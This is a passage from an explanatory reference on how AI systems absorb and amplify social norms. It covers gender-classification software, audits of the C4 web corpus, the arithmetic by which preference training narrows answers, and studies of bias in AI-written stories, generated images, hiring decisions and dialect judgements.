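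A scanner that was better at telling a weapon from a body would have helped, because that was its purpose and sorting travellers by sex was only a means to it. In 2022 the Transportation Security Administration, which runs these checkpoints, announced new software that wouldn't need the button for selecting a traveller's sex. It could spare people like Costanza-Chock the alarm, but anyone it did flag would still face the question of who should search them.

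### Wrong answers and missing answers

When IBM's software classified a darker-skinned woman as a man, the correct label was available. Engineers can reduce such errors with better data or methods, but the software had no correct label for a non-binary person. When journalists at Jezebel tested Amazon's software on photographs of non-binary people, it mislabeled every one. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) found the same lack of a non-binary label across the commercial services they audited.

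If a fraction *q* of people have no correct label, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *q*, so with *q* at 0.01 even the best software is wrong about one person in a hundred. But if the people preparing the test also give everyone one of the software's two labels, the software can score 100 per cent, and the results don't show that anyone was excluded. *Gender Shades* has this limitation. Buolamwini and Gebru inferred each person's gender from names, titles and appearance, and used two labels because the products they tested did. They called this a "reductionist view of gender".

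Trans men and women have a different problem, because one of the two labels is right for them but software that relies on anatomy may assign them the other. So the three assumptions Keyes looked for don't all harm the same people, and a team that fixes one may leave the others in place.

Adding a third label probably wouldn't solve the problem, because non-binary people don't look any particular way. Software would probably give the label to people whose faces seemed ambiguous, including many men and women, and miss non-binary people whose faces didn't. In 2020, researchers affiliated with Harvard and the software company Autodesk proposed a face database that included non-binary people. According to VentureBeat's *Study describes facial recognition system designed to identify non-binary people* (2020), Keyes thought their paper's idea of gender was contradictory and dangerous.

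Keyes's deeper objection is that people know their own gender and nobody else can assign it, so an inclusive system for assigning gender without consent is "a contradiction in terms". This is convincing for some of the uses that researchers had proposed, such as software that alerts security when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a toilet. It is less convincing as a rule for every use, because what happens after a guess matters at least as much as the guess. People guess each other's gender all the time, and someone who guesses wrong can apologise. A historian who uses software to estimate how many women appear in old newsreels can't ask them, and does nothing to them based on the guess.

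### Better and worse categories

Roy's point about formal representation applies to critics too. Buolamwini and Gebru needed two sexes and two skin-tone groups, and they admitted that three of the six points on their skin scale covered people whom others see as white, while the scale was coarse for everyone else. Keyes needed three headings to sort material. Nobody can count or compare without categories, and every set of categories leaves something out, so an omission is not by itself an objection to any of them.

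Keyes suggests that designers first ask whether a product needs gender at all, and then whether gender is what they want to know. An advertiser wants to know who might buy a dress, and can learn more from what people have been looking at than from their faces. A radiographer wants to know whether a patient could be pregnant. The sex on the form is a poor substitute, because a radiographer who relies on it will ask women of eighty and miss some trans men who could be pregnant.

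More categories aren't always better, even when they describe people more exactly. Crenshaw observed that some courts allowed Black women to use only statistics about Black women, and that one company usually employed too few of them to prove discrimination statistically. An auditor also needs groups large enough to compare, so a hospital may have to record broad categories for audits as well as the more exact ones that describe its patients. It would be a mistake to treat patients according to the audit categories.

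It also matters how much harm an ill-fitting category does and whether the person can do anything about it. Someone who finds no suitable box on a museum's visitor survey can leave it blank, but neither Costanza-Chock nor the officer operating the scanner could skip its gender selection. The right to correct a category has limits, though. People's own accounts of their gender are more reliable than a camera's classification, but a bank can't let applicants choose their own credit rating.

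Adam and Furnival built a prototype expert system for women considering a claim under sex discrimination law. Most legal expert systems of the time judged whether a case would succeed. According to Keyes and Creel, Adam's design instead showed the user past cases similar to hers and let her decide whether to go ahead. However, someone still had to decide which cases counted as similar.

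## Norms learned from text and human ratings

Language models learn norms from text and human ratings, whereas Cyc's engineers typed in their entry about speeding tickets. A view that is common, or that belongs to people with power, can become more prominent at several points between the web page and the finished answer. Some of this effect can be calculated for an idealised model that learns perfectly, and researchers have measured the rest in real corpora and real models. The distinction matters because the calculations tend to give more dramatic numbers.

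### Who writes, and what the filters remove

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a set of 365 million documents that Google researchers had built from an April 2019 copy of the web. In a sample of its pages, 51.3 per cent were hosted in the United States. India, with the world's second-largest population of English speakers, had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 per cent as many. These figures understate what Nigerians wrote, because a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, but foreign hosting is unlikely to account for a gap of three thousand to one.

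The engineers then filtered the text. They removed very short pages, pages that software couldn't confidently identify as English, and any page containing a word from a blocklist originally written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages removed by the blocklist into groups by topic. Only 31 per cent fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed pages that they read, 22 per cent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual.

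They also used software to estimate the dialect of each page. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English.

The blocklist explains less of C4's final mix than these removal rates suggest. African American English makes up 0.07 per cent of C4. Working back from the removal rates, it made up only about 0.11 per cent before the blocklist, so most of the scarcity had other causes. People may write differently on web pages than they talk, and the earlier filters may have removed some dialect. The software had also learned to identify dialects from tweets, and it would have classed a Black lawyer's brief in standard English as White-aligned. The audit therefore measures how much text in each dialect survived, not how much writing by Black authors did. For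 someone who wants a model to handle African American English, the 42 per cent loss matters more because there was so little to begin with.

Some evidence suggests that a slant in the corpus reaches the model. Dodge and colleagues asked a model first trained on C4 to choose between people of two ethnicities in 294,000 questions. Its answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". In C4 itself, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 per cent near "Arab". The gap disappeared in C4's pages from Al Jazeera. The researchers say they haven't shown a causal link, but the comparison shows that the choice of sources changes the corpus's slant.

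Engineers have also selected pages for quality. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a corpus built from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and cites evidence that models trained on it favoured American views. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in 12 open corpora, describes one of them, FineWeb-Edu, as strictly favouring educational text over everyday language. Both methods filter out a good deal of spam, but they also define good writing by the taste of a particular public.

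The best-known general argument about such corpora comes from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") argued that a bigger corpus isn't necessarily more diverse. People with good internet access write more of the web, harassment drives others off the sites where engineers collect text, and word filters remove some of what is left. The four also argued that a model trained on old text may preserve old norms after a social movement has changed how people talk. Gebru and Mitchell worked at Google, and both were out of the company within months of a dispute over the paper. The paper's title describes a model as something that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. That description seems to fit today's models much less well, but the argument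 about the corpus doesn't depend on it, because a model that understood every page in C4 would still have learned from far more American pages than Nigerian ones.

### Choosing one continuation

Suppose that 70 per cent of texts complete a sentence one way and 30 per cent another, and that a model has learned these frequencies exactly. What users see then depends on a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the software squares the probabilities:

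0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

The majority's version now appears about 84 per cent of the time. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, it appears every time. In the family dinner example, where a grandmother cooked in 10 per cent of the texts, a temperature of 0.5 would cut her share to about 2.5 per cent.

A temperature of 2 would do the opposite, lowering the 70 per cent to about 60. But the setting applies to every word, so raising it also makes plainly wrong words more likely. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) includes a story generated at 1.4 that begins at an airport and ends in scraps of computer code. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which higher temperatures were only weakly related to novelty and more strongly to incoherence. Designers therefore have a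 good reason to keep the temperature low, but doing so also makes the minority's version rarer.

### What becomes of a 30 per cent minority

Human ratings can have a much larger effect. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company uses raters' choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a single score. The training assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

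P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores, or rewards, and exp is the exponential function. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the value of *r*_A − *r*_B that fits their choices is ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

The company then adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. There is a standard result for the best trade-off between the two, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives in a few lines:

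π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

- *y* is a possible answer to a given prompt.
- π₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives this answer.
- π(*y*) is the probability that the tuned model gives it.
- *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward.
- β is the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the model move further.
- *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the original model was equally likely to give A or B, and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of A become exp(ln(7/3)/0.1), which is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. Users would then see B about once in 4,800 answers, even though 30% of raters preferred it. According to Slocum and colleagues, engineers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so this example shows the weakest effect in that range. At 0.01, the odds in favour of A are about 6 × 10³⁶ to 1.

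Even if the original model had given B 99 times out of 100, the tuned model would still favour A by about 48 to 1. A split of just 55 to 45 among the raters is enough to give A 88 per cent of the answers. The original odds stay the same only if the raters are exactly tied.

The calculation assumes two possible answers, a reward model that reproduces the raters' split exactly, and training that reaches the best trade-off. In practice there are countless possible answers, and the reward model estimates most splits from ratings of other answers. Engineers also stop training before it reaches the best trade-off, which the model may be unable to represent at all. Only some of these differences soften the effect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a simpler case, in which an answer is either valid or not, and predicts that a model that can't reach the best trade-off will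 tend to collapse onto a narrow set of answers when β is small.

Researchers disagree about why the answers become less varied. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the pursuit of the highest average reward and treats the penalty as a limit on the problem. The formula supports the second view, because as β approaches zero the model gives A every time. But Slocum and colleagues have a point about the penalty, because β controls both how varied the answers are and how far the model may move from the original, so a company can't increase one without restricting the other.

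*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a study by Liu that measured the diversity of real models' answers at successive stages of training. Training on example answers preserved diversity, but training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in the TruthfulQA test produced answers that all meant the same thing. Diversity fell, as the formula predicts, though the effect was nowhere near 4,800 to 1. TruthfulQA is also an awkward test of diversity, because its questions have true answers and a model that always gives the true one has lost no diversity worth keeping.

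### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favor the more common answer even when two answers are equally good, because people like text that feels familiar. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings, matched by prompt and correctness score. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful when a base model gave it a higher probability.

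The researchers describe this by adding a term to the reward:

reward = real quality + *w* × ln π₀(*y*)

Here *w* is the strength of the preference for typical text, which the researchers estimated at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With this reward, the best trade-off raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + *w*/β. If *w* is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the power is 6.7, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.15. Two equally good answers that started at 70 and 30 per cent would end up with odds of nearly 300 to 1. These figures are only a rough illustration, because the researchers measured typicality as an average per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

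The measurement is good evidence that raters favour typical text, which matters to the feminist critique because "typical" here means typical of the corpus. If the corpus contains few households in which a grandmother cooks, raters who prefer typical text will make such households rarer still in the model's output, even if they have no opinion about them. But the study doesn't show whose sense of the familiar the ratings reflect. A rater who grew up in such a household might well find the grandmother more familiar than the roast.

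### Who rates, and whom the models match

Companies publish little about their raters. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) collects figures from two 2022 papers. About half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34. At Anthropic, 68 per cent were white. These figures are too old to describe the people who rate today's models, but they are a reason not to assume that all raters are American. A rater's nationality may have limited influence on the ratings anyway, since someone in Manila who follows guidelines from San Francisco is partly judging what the company would call helpful.

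Researchers can instead ask whose judgements a model's output resembles. For *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries. Some judged the acceptability of 300 everyday actions, such as telling a woman what to do, and others judged whether 300 statements were hate speech. The researchers averaged the judgements of each demographic group and correlated these averages with the labels in two datasets and the output of five models. A correlation of 1 would mean that a group's averages rose and fell perfectly with the labels or output.

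GPT-4's answers about everyday actions correlated at 0.74 with the judgements of people from English-speaking countries and at 0.47 with those of people from Latin American countries. The correlation was 0.73 for women, 0.69 for men and 0.55 for non-binary people. But it was also 0.74 for people from the countries that the researchers group as "Confucian". Perspective, a widely used tool for detecting abusive comments, was another exception, as it matched white people's judgements of hate speech less well than those of any other ethnic group.

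Some of these gaps look larger than they are because the groups supplied very different numbers of judgements. People from English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 judgements of everyday actions, about 28 per action, while people from Latin American countries supplied 281, fewer than one per action. An average of 28 opinions is steadier than a single opinion, so it will correlate better with almost anything. The four ethnic groups with the most judgements rank in the same order by number of judgements as by match with GPT-4. But the number of judgements can't be the whole explanation, because people from the Baltic countries supplied only 140 and their judgements still had a correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4's. The regions probably do differ, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

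Santy and colleagues also noticed that each dataset's labels matched the judgements of the kinds of people who had labelled it. For instance, the labellers of the dataset about everyday actions were mostly white, college-educated American women, and its labels closely matched the judgements of all these groups. This is also a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the choice of labellers affects the result.

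The comparison of base and fine-tuned models described near the start of this reference also found the closest match with white and college-educated people. But models don't match the same group on every subject. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) found that when PaLM, a Google model from 2022, was given a survey question about having homosexual neighbours, its answers were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of people in the Netherlands.

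### What a rating leaves out

Drawing on Haraway and Harding, Arzberger and colleagues argue that what people value depends on their situation, and that a rating records the choice without the situation. This is their main concern, and a more representative group of raters wouldn't solve it. In their example, a rater under acute stress compares two answers to a request for advice about stress. One offers practical steps and the other sympathy, and the rater picks sympathy. The training data records only that choice, so the model learns to offer sympathy to everyone.

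This happens because the reward in the formula depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who was asking or why. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the raters are acutely stressed and 90 per cent of them prefer sympathy, while 80 per cent of the others prefer practical steps. Sympathy then wins 55 per cent of the ratings overall. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model offers sympathy 88 per cent of the time. The calmer users, most of whom wanted practical steps, would get them about one time in eight.

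The example is hypothetical, and part of the problem is that the prompt says too little. A model can learn to respond differently to a user who writes "I can't stop crying" and one who writes "I have three deadlines on Friday". The objection has more force when people wouldn't think to mention the relevant fact, or wouldn't want to. It also applies to the standard ways of settling disagreement between labellers, which are to take a majority vote or an average. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label from Somewhere* that these methods don't record who held which view or why. They propose having labellers record which parts of their background shaped a judgement.

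Some ratings may not express a value at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives several reasons, including that raters may be in a hurry, have no opinion but have to choose anyway, or agree about what matters but understand "helpful" differently. The French government runs a public website, compar:IA, where people compare answers from different models. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that visitors may prefer an answer because it arrived faster. A company that trained a model on these votes could amplify that preference for speed just as easily as it could amplify a preference for one kind of family.

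### Models that learn from other models

The output of one model can become training text for the next. Suppose each new model learns only from its predecessor's output, and the software always samples at a temperature of 0.5. A view expressed in 70 per cent of the original texts would appear in 84 per cent of the first model's output, 97 per cent of the second's and 99.9 per cent of the third's.

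Text written by people slows this down a great deal. If half of every new corpus comes from people, who still split 70 to 30, the majority's share levels off at about 83 per cent of the corpus and about 96 per cent of the models' output, so the minority view becomes rare but doesn't vanish. Both calculations leave out the ratings, which would raise the majority's share further, and any effort by engineers to keep machine-made text out.

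In 2019, the C4 corpus already contained some machine-made text that could feed this loop. Google's patent site contributed more text to C4 than any other website. More than a tenth of those patents came from offices that normally require a language other than English, so many were probably machine translations. Dodge and colleagues expected the share of machine-made text on the web to grow. Their audit shows that such text gets into a corpus, but it doesn't measure the effect on later models.

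Models also increasingly do the rating. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites studies in which AI judges preferred text they found easy to predict, and preferred typical AI style to less predictable human writing. Its own, more reassuring result is that fine-tuning made the models' writing more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges.

Companies have their own reason to worry when a model's answers are too similar. Many train a model on its own attempts at a problem and reward the attempts that succeed. *PRISM* (2026) explains that if all the attempts are variants of one solution, the training has nothing better to reward and progress stalls. A company that doesn't care about minority views may therefore still pay for research into keeping answers varied.

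### Training that keeps disagreement

Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which splits the penalty in two so that β controls only how closely the model follows the original and a new number, α, controls how varied its answers are. The best trade-off then raises the raters' split to the power 1/α instead of 1/β. If α is 1, a 70 to 30 split among the raters stays at 70 to 30, apart from the original model's remaining influence. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already called the extreme result of the usual method "preference collapse" and proposed a different penalty designed to match the raters' preferences.

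When Slocum and colleagues tried their method on a small open model, they got more varied answers with less loss of quality than a higher temperature causes. But they got the best results from a setting between the usual method and full proportionality, and they suspect that errors in the ratings are one reason. Raters of the data they used disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to chance. Majority rule works well for removing careless mistakes but treats minorities badly, and a company can't tell from vote counts alone whether a dissenting rating is a mistake or a minority view. An "unsure" button, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends, would at least separate some of the uncertain ratings from real disagreement.

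Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler remedy that needs no new training. They ask the model for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking the model for all the answers it could give, so the gain may not come from the probabilities. Tuning seems to leave much of the variety in the model, and a designer can recover some of it by asking for more than one answer.

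None of this helps if raters never see the answer they would have chosen. For example, if both answers in a pair have the mother cooking, raters can't choose one in which the grandmother cooks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that the usual way of collecting preferences can't teach a model certain preferences, and introduces a dataset meant to capture more of them. It doesn't recommend that models follow every preference, and a company has good reason to ignore some, such as a taste for flattery. Santy and colleagues recommend publishing every labeller's judgement instead of an average, so that later users of the data can decide which disagreements to keep.

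Even a model that matched the proportions in its texts exactly would give some users the wrong suggestion. If 10 per cent of the texts had a grandmother cooking dinner, the model would suggest "grandmother" to one user in ten, chosen at random. Most users whose grandmother cooked would still get "mother", and some whose mother cooked would get "grandmother". Keeping the less common answer in the model makes a better suggestion possible, but the assistant still has to find out who cooked for this user, or let the user finish the sentence.

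## What tests of AI output show

If training works roughly as those calculations suggest, the most common answer in a corpus should be even more common in a model's output. Researchers check this by comparing the output with a baseline. Suppose that 70 per cent of the animals in a corpus of stories are male. A model has copied the pattern if 70 per cent of the animals in its own stories are male, amplified it if 95 per cent are, and reversed it if only 30 per cent are.

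Researchers often have trouble finding the right baseline for AI output. Companies seldom publish their training data, so researchers compare the output with employment statistics or with what people write when given the same task. A model can reproduce its training data exactly and still exaggerate real-world patterns, because the data may already exaggerate them.

### Talking animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a line in which an animal says it must go to the river, a farm, a kitchen or a store. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the prompt didn't indicate its sex. The researchers collected 23,800 continuations of up to three sentences and used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal. News reports called the continuations children's stories, although the prompt doesn't mention children.

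The models wrote "he" in 40.6 per cent of the stories (9,673 males) and "she" in 2.2 per cent (513 females). In almost all the rest, they wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name.

The researchers compared the models with 1,327 people who had completed nearly the same line in an earlier survey. People wrote "he" 39.8 per cent of the time and "she" 13.4 per cent. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely to produce a female animal, but the models' figure covers all four settings, while the people wrote only about the river. In the models' river stories, 31.6 per cent of the animals were male and 2.8 per cent were female. When only river stories are compared, the models produced female animals about a fifth as often as people did, and they produced male ones less often too.

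Both figures are low because the models avoided gender more than people did. Of the animals they called "he" or "she", people made 25 per cent female and the models 8 per cent. Nield (2026), in *'Virtually Absent'*, cites a count of 300 popular children's books in which male animals appeared twice as often as female ones, so about a third of the gendered animals were female. The models therefore amplified a bias towards male animals that already existed among people and in books.

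Finkley and colleagues suspect that companies have trained their models to avoid gender when it is unclear, and that this caution has removed the female characters. Replacing pronouns in the people's stories with "it" at random, until the stories were as neutral as the models' own, would leave about 26 per cent of the animals male and 9 per cent female. The models' actual figures are further apart, so "it" seems to have replaced "she" more often than "he", which gives the suspicion some support. The University of Washington (2026) reports that cats, ducks and birds were the only common animals in the books that were female slightly more often than male. In the river stories, the models left 88.6 per cent of cats and 98.7 per cent of birds without a sex, but only 35.9 per cent of dogs.

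The differences between the models fit this explanation less well. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Writer | "It" or no pronoun | "He" | "She" | Females among gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
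| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People (river only) | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

OLMo3 avoided gender most often and came closest to people's split between male and female characters, while the two models that avoided gender least produced hardly any female characters. So a model can be neutral most of the time without leaving female characters out of the rest. Something else in the training must differ, but nobody outside the companies knows what. Temperature had little effect over the range tested. OpenAI's newer model skewed more male than its older one, so such gaps don't necessarily close by themselves.

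The researchers didn't count pronouns in any training corpus, so the study can't show whether the models amplified patterns in their training data. The survey is also an imperfect comparison because its respondents were readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, and they may write "she" more often than most people do.

### A festival in every village

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) examines the plots of stories written by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Rettberg and Wigers used prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" for 236 nationalities, 50 times each. The 11,800 stories had the expected scenery, with fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Israel and Palestine.

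The settings differed, but the great majority of the stories had the same plot. The protagonist lives in a small town or returns to one, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and solves the problem by organising a community event. In the American version, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city and stays on as an artist or organiser. A Norwegian girl meets forest spirits who warn her about developers. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist teaches everyone the old dances. The stories contained almost no romance or serious conflict.

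Rettberg and Wigers cite Haraway because they think a story matters when it comes from a specific person in a specific situation. They found that each AI-generated story seemed to come from such a person when read alone, but that this impression disappeared when they read many together. This is hard for users to notice, because they normally see one answer and have no reason to ask for fifty.

It is less clear whose norm the festival plot reflects. Rettberg and Wigers point to the mostly American training data and mention self-published novels and Hallmark's television films as possible sources. But Hallmark's films are mostly love stories, and the model gave Americans the same plot as everyone else, although American fiction is much more varied. Training on human preferences, which narrows a model's answers whatever the corpus contains, could explain the sameness equally well. The researchers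 had no matching set of stories by people, and they used one model and one very bare request. Their evidence that the stories are alike is strong, but the American origin of the plot is a guess.

### Pictures of people at work

Pictures of workers are easier to judge because governments collect employment statistics. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) asked two image generators for four pictures of each job on a long list in March and April 2024. They discarded pictures without a visible face, which left 602, and compared the share of women in them with Finnish employment statistics.

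| Women's share of the job in Finland | Women in Ideogram's pictures | Women in DALL·E 3's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| 60–90% | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| 40–60% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| 10–40% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram matched the gender balance of the Finnish workforce remarkably well. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 exaggerated men's majority in male-dominated jobs and showed mostly men even in female-dominated ones. This differs from exaggerating job stereotypes, which would mean showing almost only women in female-dominated jobs. Leppälampi and colleagues cite a study of 15,000 pictures in which its predecessor, DALL·E 2, showed too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones. Because two versions of one company's product departed from reality in different ways, claims about "image generators" need to specify the product and date.

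Ideogram got the numbers of men and women right but portrayed them differently. About three quarters of its women were smiling, compared with a third of its men. Women do more of the jobs in which smiling is expected, which explains part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because in jobs where women are the majority, 82 per cent of the women smiled and 50 per cent of the men. Signs of ageing appeared on 19 per cent of the women and 45 per cent of the men. Women made up 30 per cent of Ideogram's people when the researchers added "professor" to a subject, and 55 per cent when they added "student".

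The researchers had no count of how often real workers smile in photographs, so they can't say whether Ideogram copied that pattern or amplified it. A much larger study of age allows a better comparison, because American census data show that working men and women are about the same age. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Berkeley examined 1.4 million online images and videos, and DIGIT reports that women looked younger than men across thousands of occupations and social roles. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to write résumés for people with typical male and female names. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger on average and then ranked them as less qualified.

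The ages in ChatGPT's résumés therefore matched pictures on the internet but not the actual workforce. This is some of the better evidence that AI output copies a slant found online, because the researchers measured a plausible source as well as the output. However, it doesn't prove that the pictures caused the ages in the résumés, since written descriptions of women may have the same slant.

### Corrections that go wrong

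Companies can adjust a system to counteract its defaults, but they sometimes overcorrect. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after users asked for German soldiers from 1943 and some of the soldiers in the results were Black or Asian. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

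This reversed the historical record and did not favor white people. Two years later, though, the Google generator in Balestrio's test defaulted to white people almost every time. The products and prompts differ, so the two results don't establish a trend, but they do show that the racial default in generated pictures depends heavily on how a company chooses to handle it.

A correction can also burden the people that critics of dominant norms want to protect. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues gave 13 queer artists access to GPT-4 and DALL·E 3 and discussed the results with them in workshops. The artists struggled with the relentlessly cheerful tone of the output and the models' avoidance of sexual content. They worked around some of the restrictions and still found some value in the tools.

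The web contains plenty of sexual material, so the model's restrictions on it must come mostly from choices the company made afterwards. These restrictions reversed a pattern in the source data but still made some artists' lives harder to depict than others'. A study of thirteen people can't show how common the problem is, and this one had no comparison group of straight artists. A straight painter of nudes would presumably have hit the same restrictions. Still, a rule against sexual content takes more away from people whose work is about sexuality, even though it applies to everyone.

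### The same résumé under two names

Tests of hiring have an advantage over tests of stories because researchers agree that two applications identical except for the name should get the same result. They can apply this standard without knowing what was in the corpus.

Some of these tests found what feminist critics would expect. Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi had mid-sized open-source models choose between equally qualified men and women, and eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* (2025) reports that the models were more likely to recommend the men, especially for better-paid jobs. Ivan Yamshchikov and colleagues asked five models what salary a job applicant should request, using profiles that differed only in gender (TNW, 2025). In one case, OpenAI's o3 suggested $280,000 for a woman and $400,000 for a man, according to Macao News. This widely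 reported difference is a single example, so it is weak evidence of the average gap.

Other tests found the opposite. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs, one with a male name and one with a female name, for 70 occupations. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so differences between the CVs cancelled out. All 22 models chose the female name more often, with an overall rate of 56.9 per cent. They also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt, a bias unrelated to any social group.

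An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than similar candidates. An employer who checked only for discrimination against women would have found none. Crenshaw described the same problem in the courts, but here the average hides bias against Black men rather than Black women.

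These results don't contradict each other, because the researchers used different models and set them different tasks. A model could pick women more often when choosing between two CVs and still advise women to ask for less money. The preference for women may be a side effect of training meant to stop models from favouring men. Finkley and colleagues mention a similar explanation for Spillner's finding that ChatGPT's stories had a surprisingly large number of women in some male-dominated fields. To confirm it, researchers would have to run the same test on one model before and after that training. None of these tests followed real applicants, so they don't show how many people got or lost a job.

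### Whose English

*AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models judge people by their dialect. The researchers matched tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English that meant the same thing. They then presented each text as somebody's words and asked the models about the speaker, without mentioning race.

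The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was what the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7 per cent of those speakers, against 62.1 per cent of speakers of standard English. In an imaginary murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of the second. Models trained with human feedback gave much more favourable answers when asked about Black people directly, but the training had not removed the dialect gap.

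The adjectives the models associated with these speakers most resembled those that American students had applied to Black people in surveys from before the civil rights movement. Old prejudice is therefore a plausible source of the associations, though the surveys were about a group of people and the experiment was about a way of writing. The models in the study are now old, so its exact percentages may not hold for current ones. The finding more likely to last is that a gap can shrink on commonly used tests but persist on tests that few people think to run.

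A writing assistant can also change the writer's English. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five participants, chosen at random, got suggestions from GPT-4o of up to ten words at a time, shown in grey text that they could accept by pressing a key.

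The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. While preparing the experiment, the researchers tried adding the instruction "Give American suggestions" and found that the model defaulted to Western suggestions with or without it, so American was the unmarked category. The model switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had typed enough Indian context. A better prompt would therefore probably have helped, but an autocomplete tool doesn't let the user write one.

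The suggestions made Indian and American writing harder to tell apart. The researchers trained a simple program to guess the writer's country from the text. It was right 90.6 per cent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 55 per cent it would have scored by always guessing "India". The emails don't mention festivals or dishes, which suggests that the change goes beyond the choice of topic. The researchers also checked whether the assistant had merely corrected Indian writers' grammar, but it hadn't significantly reduced their errors.

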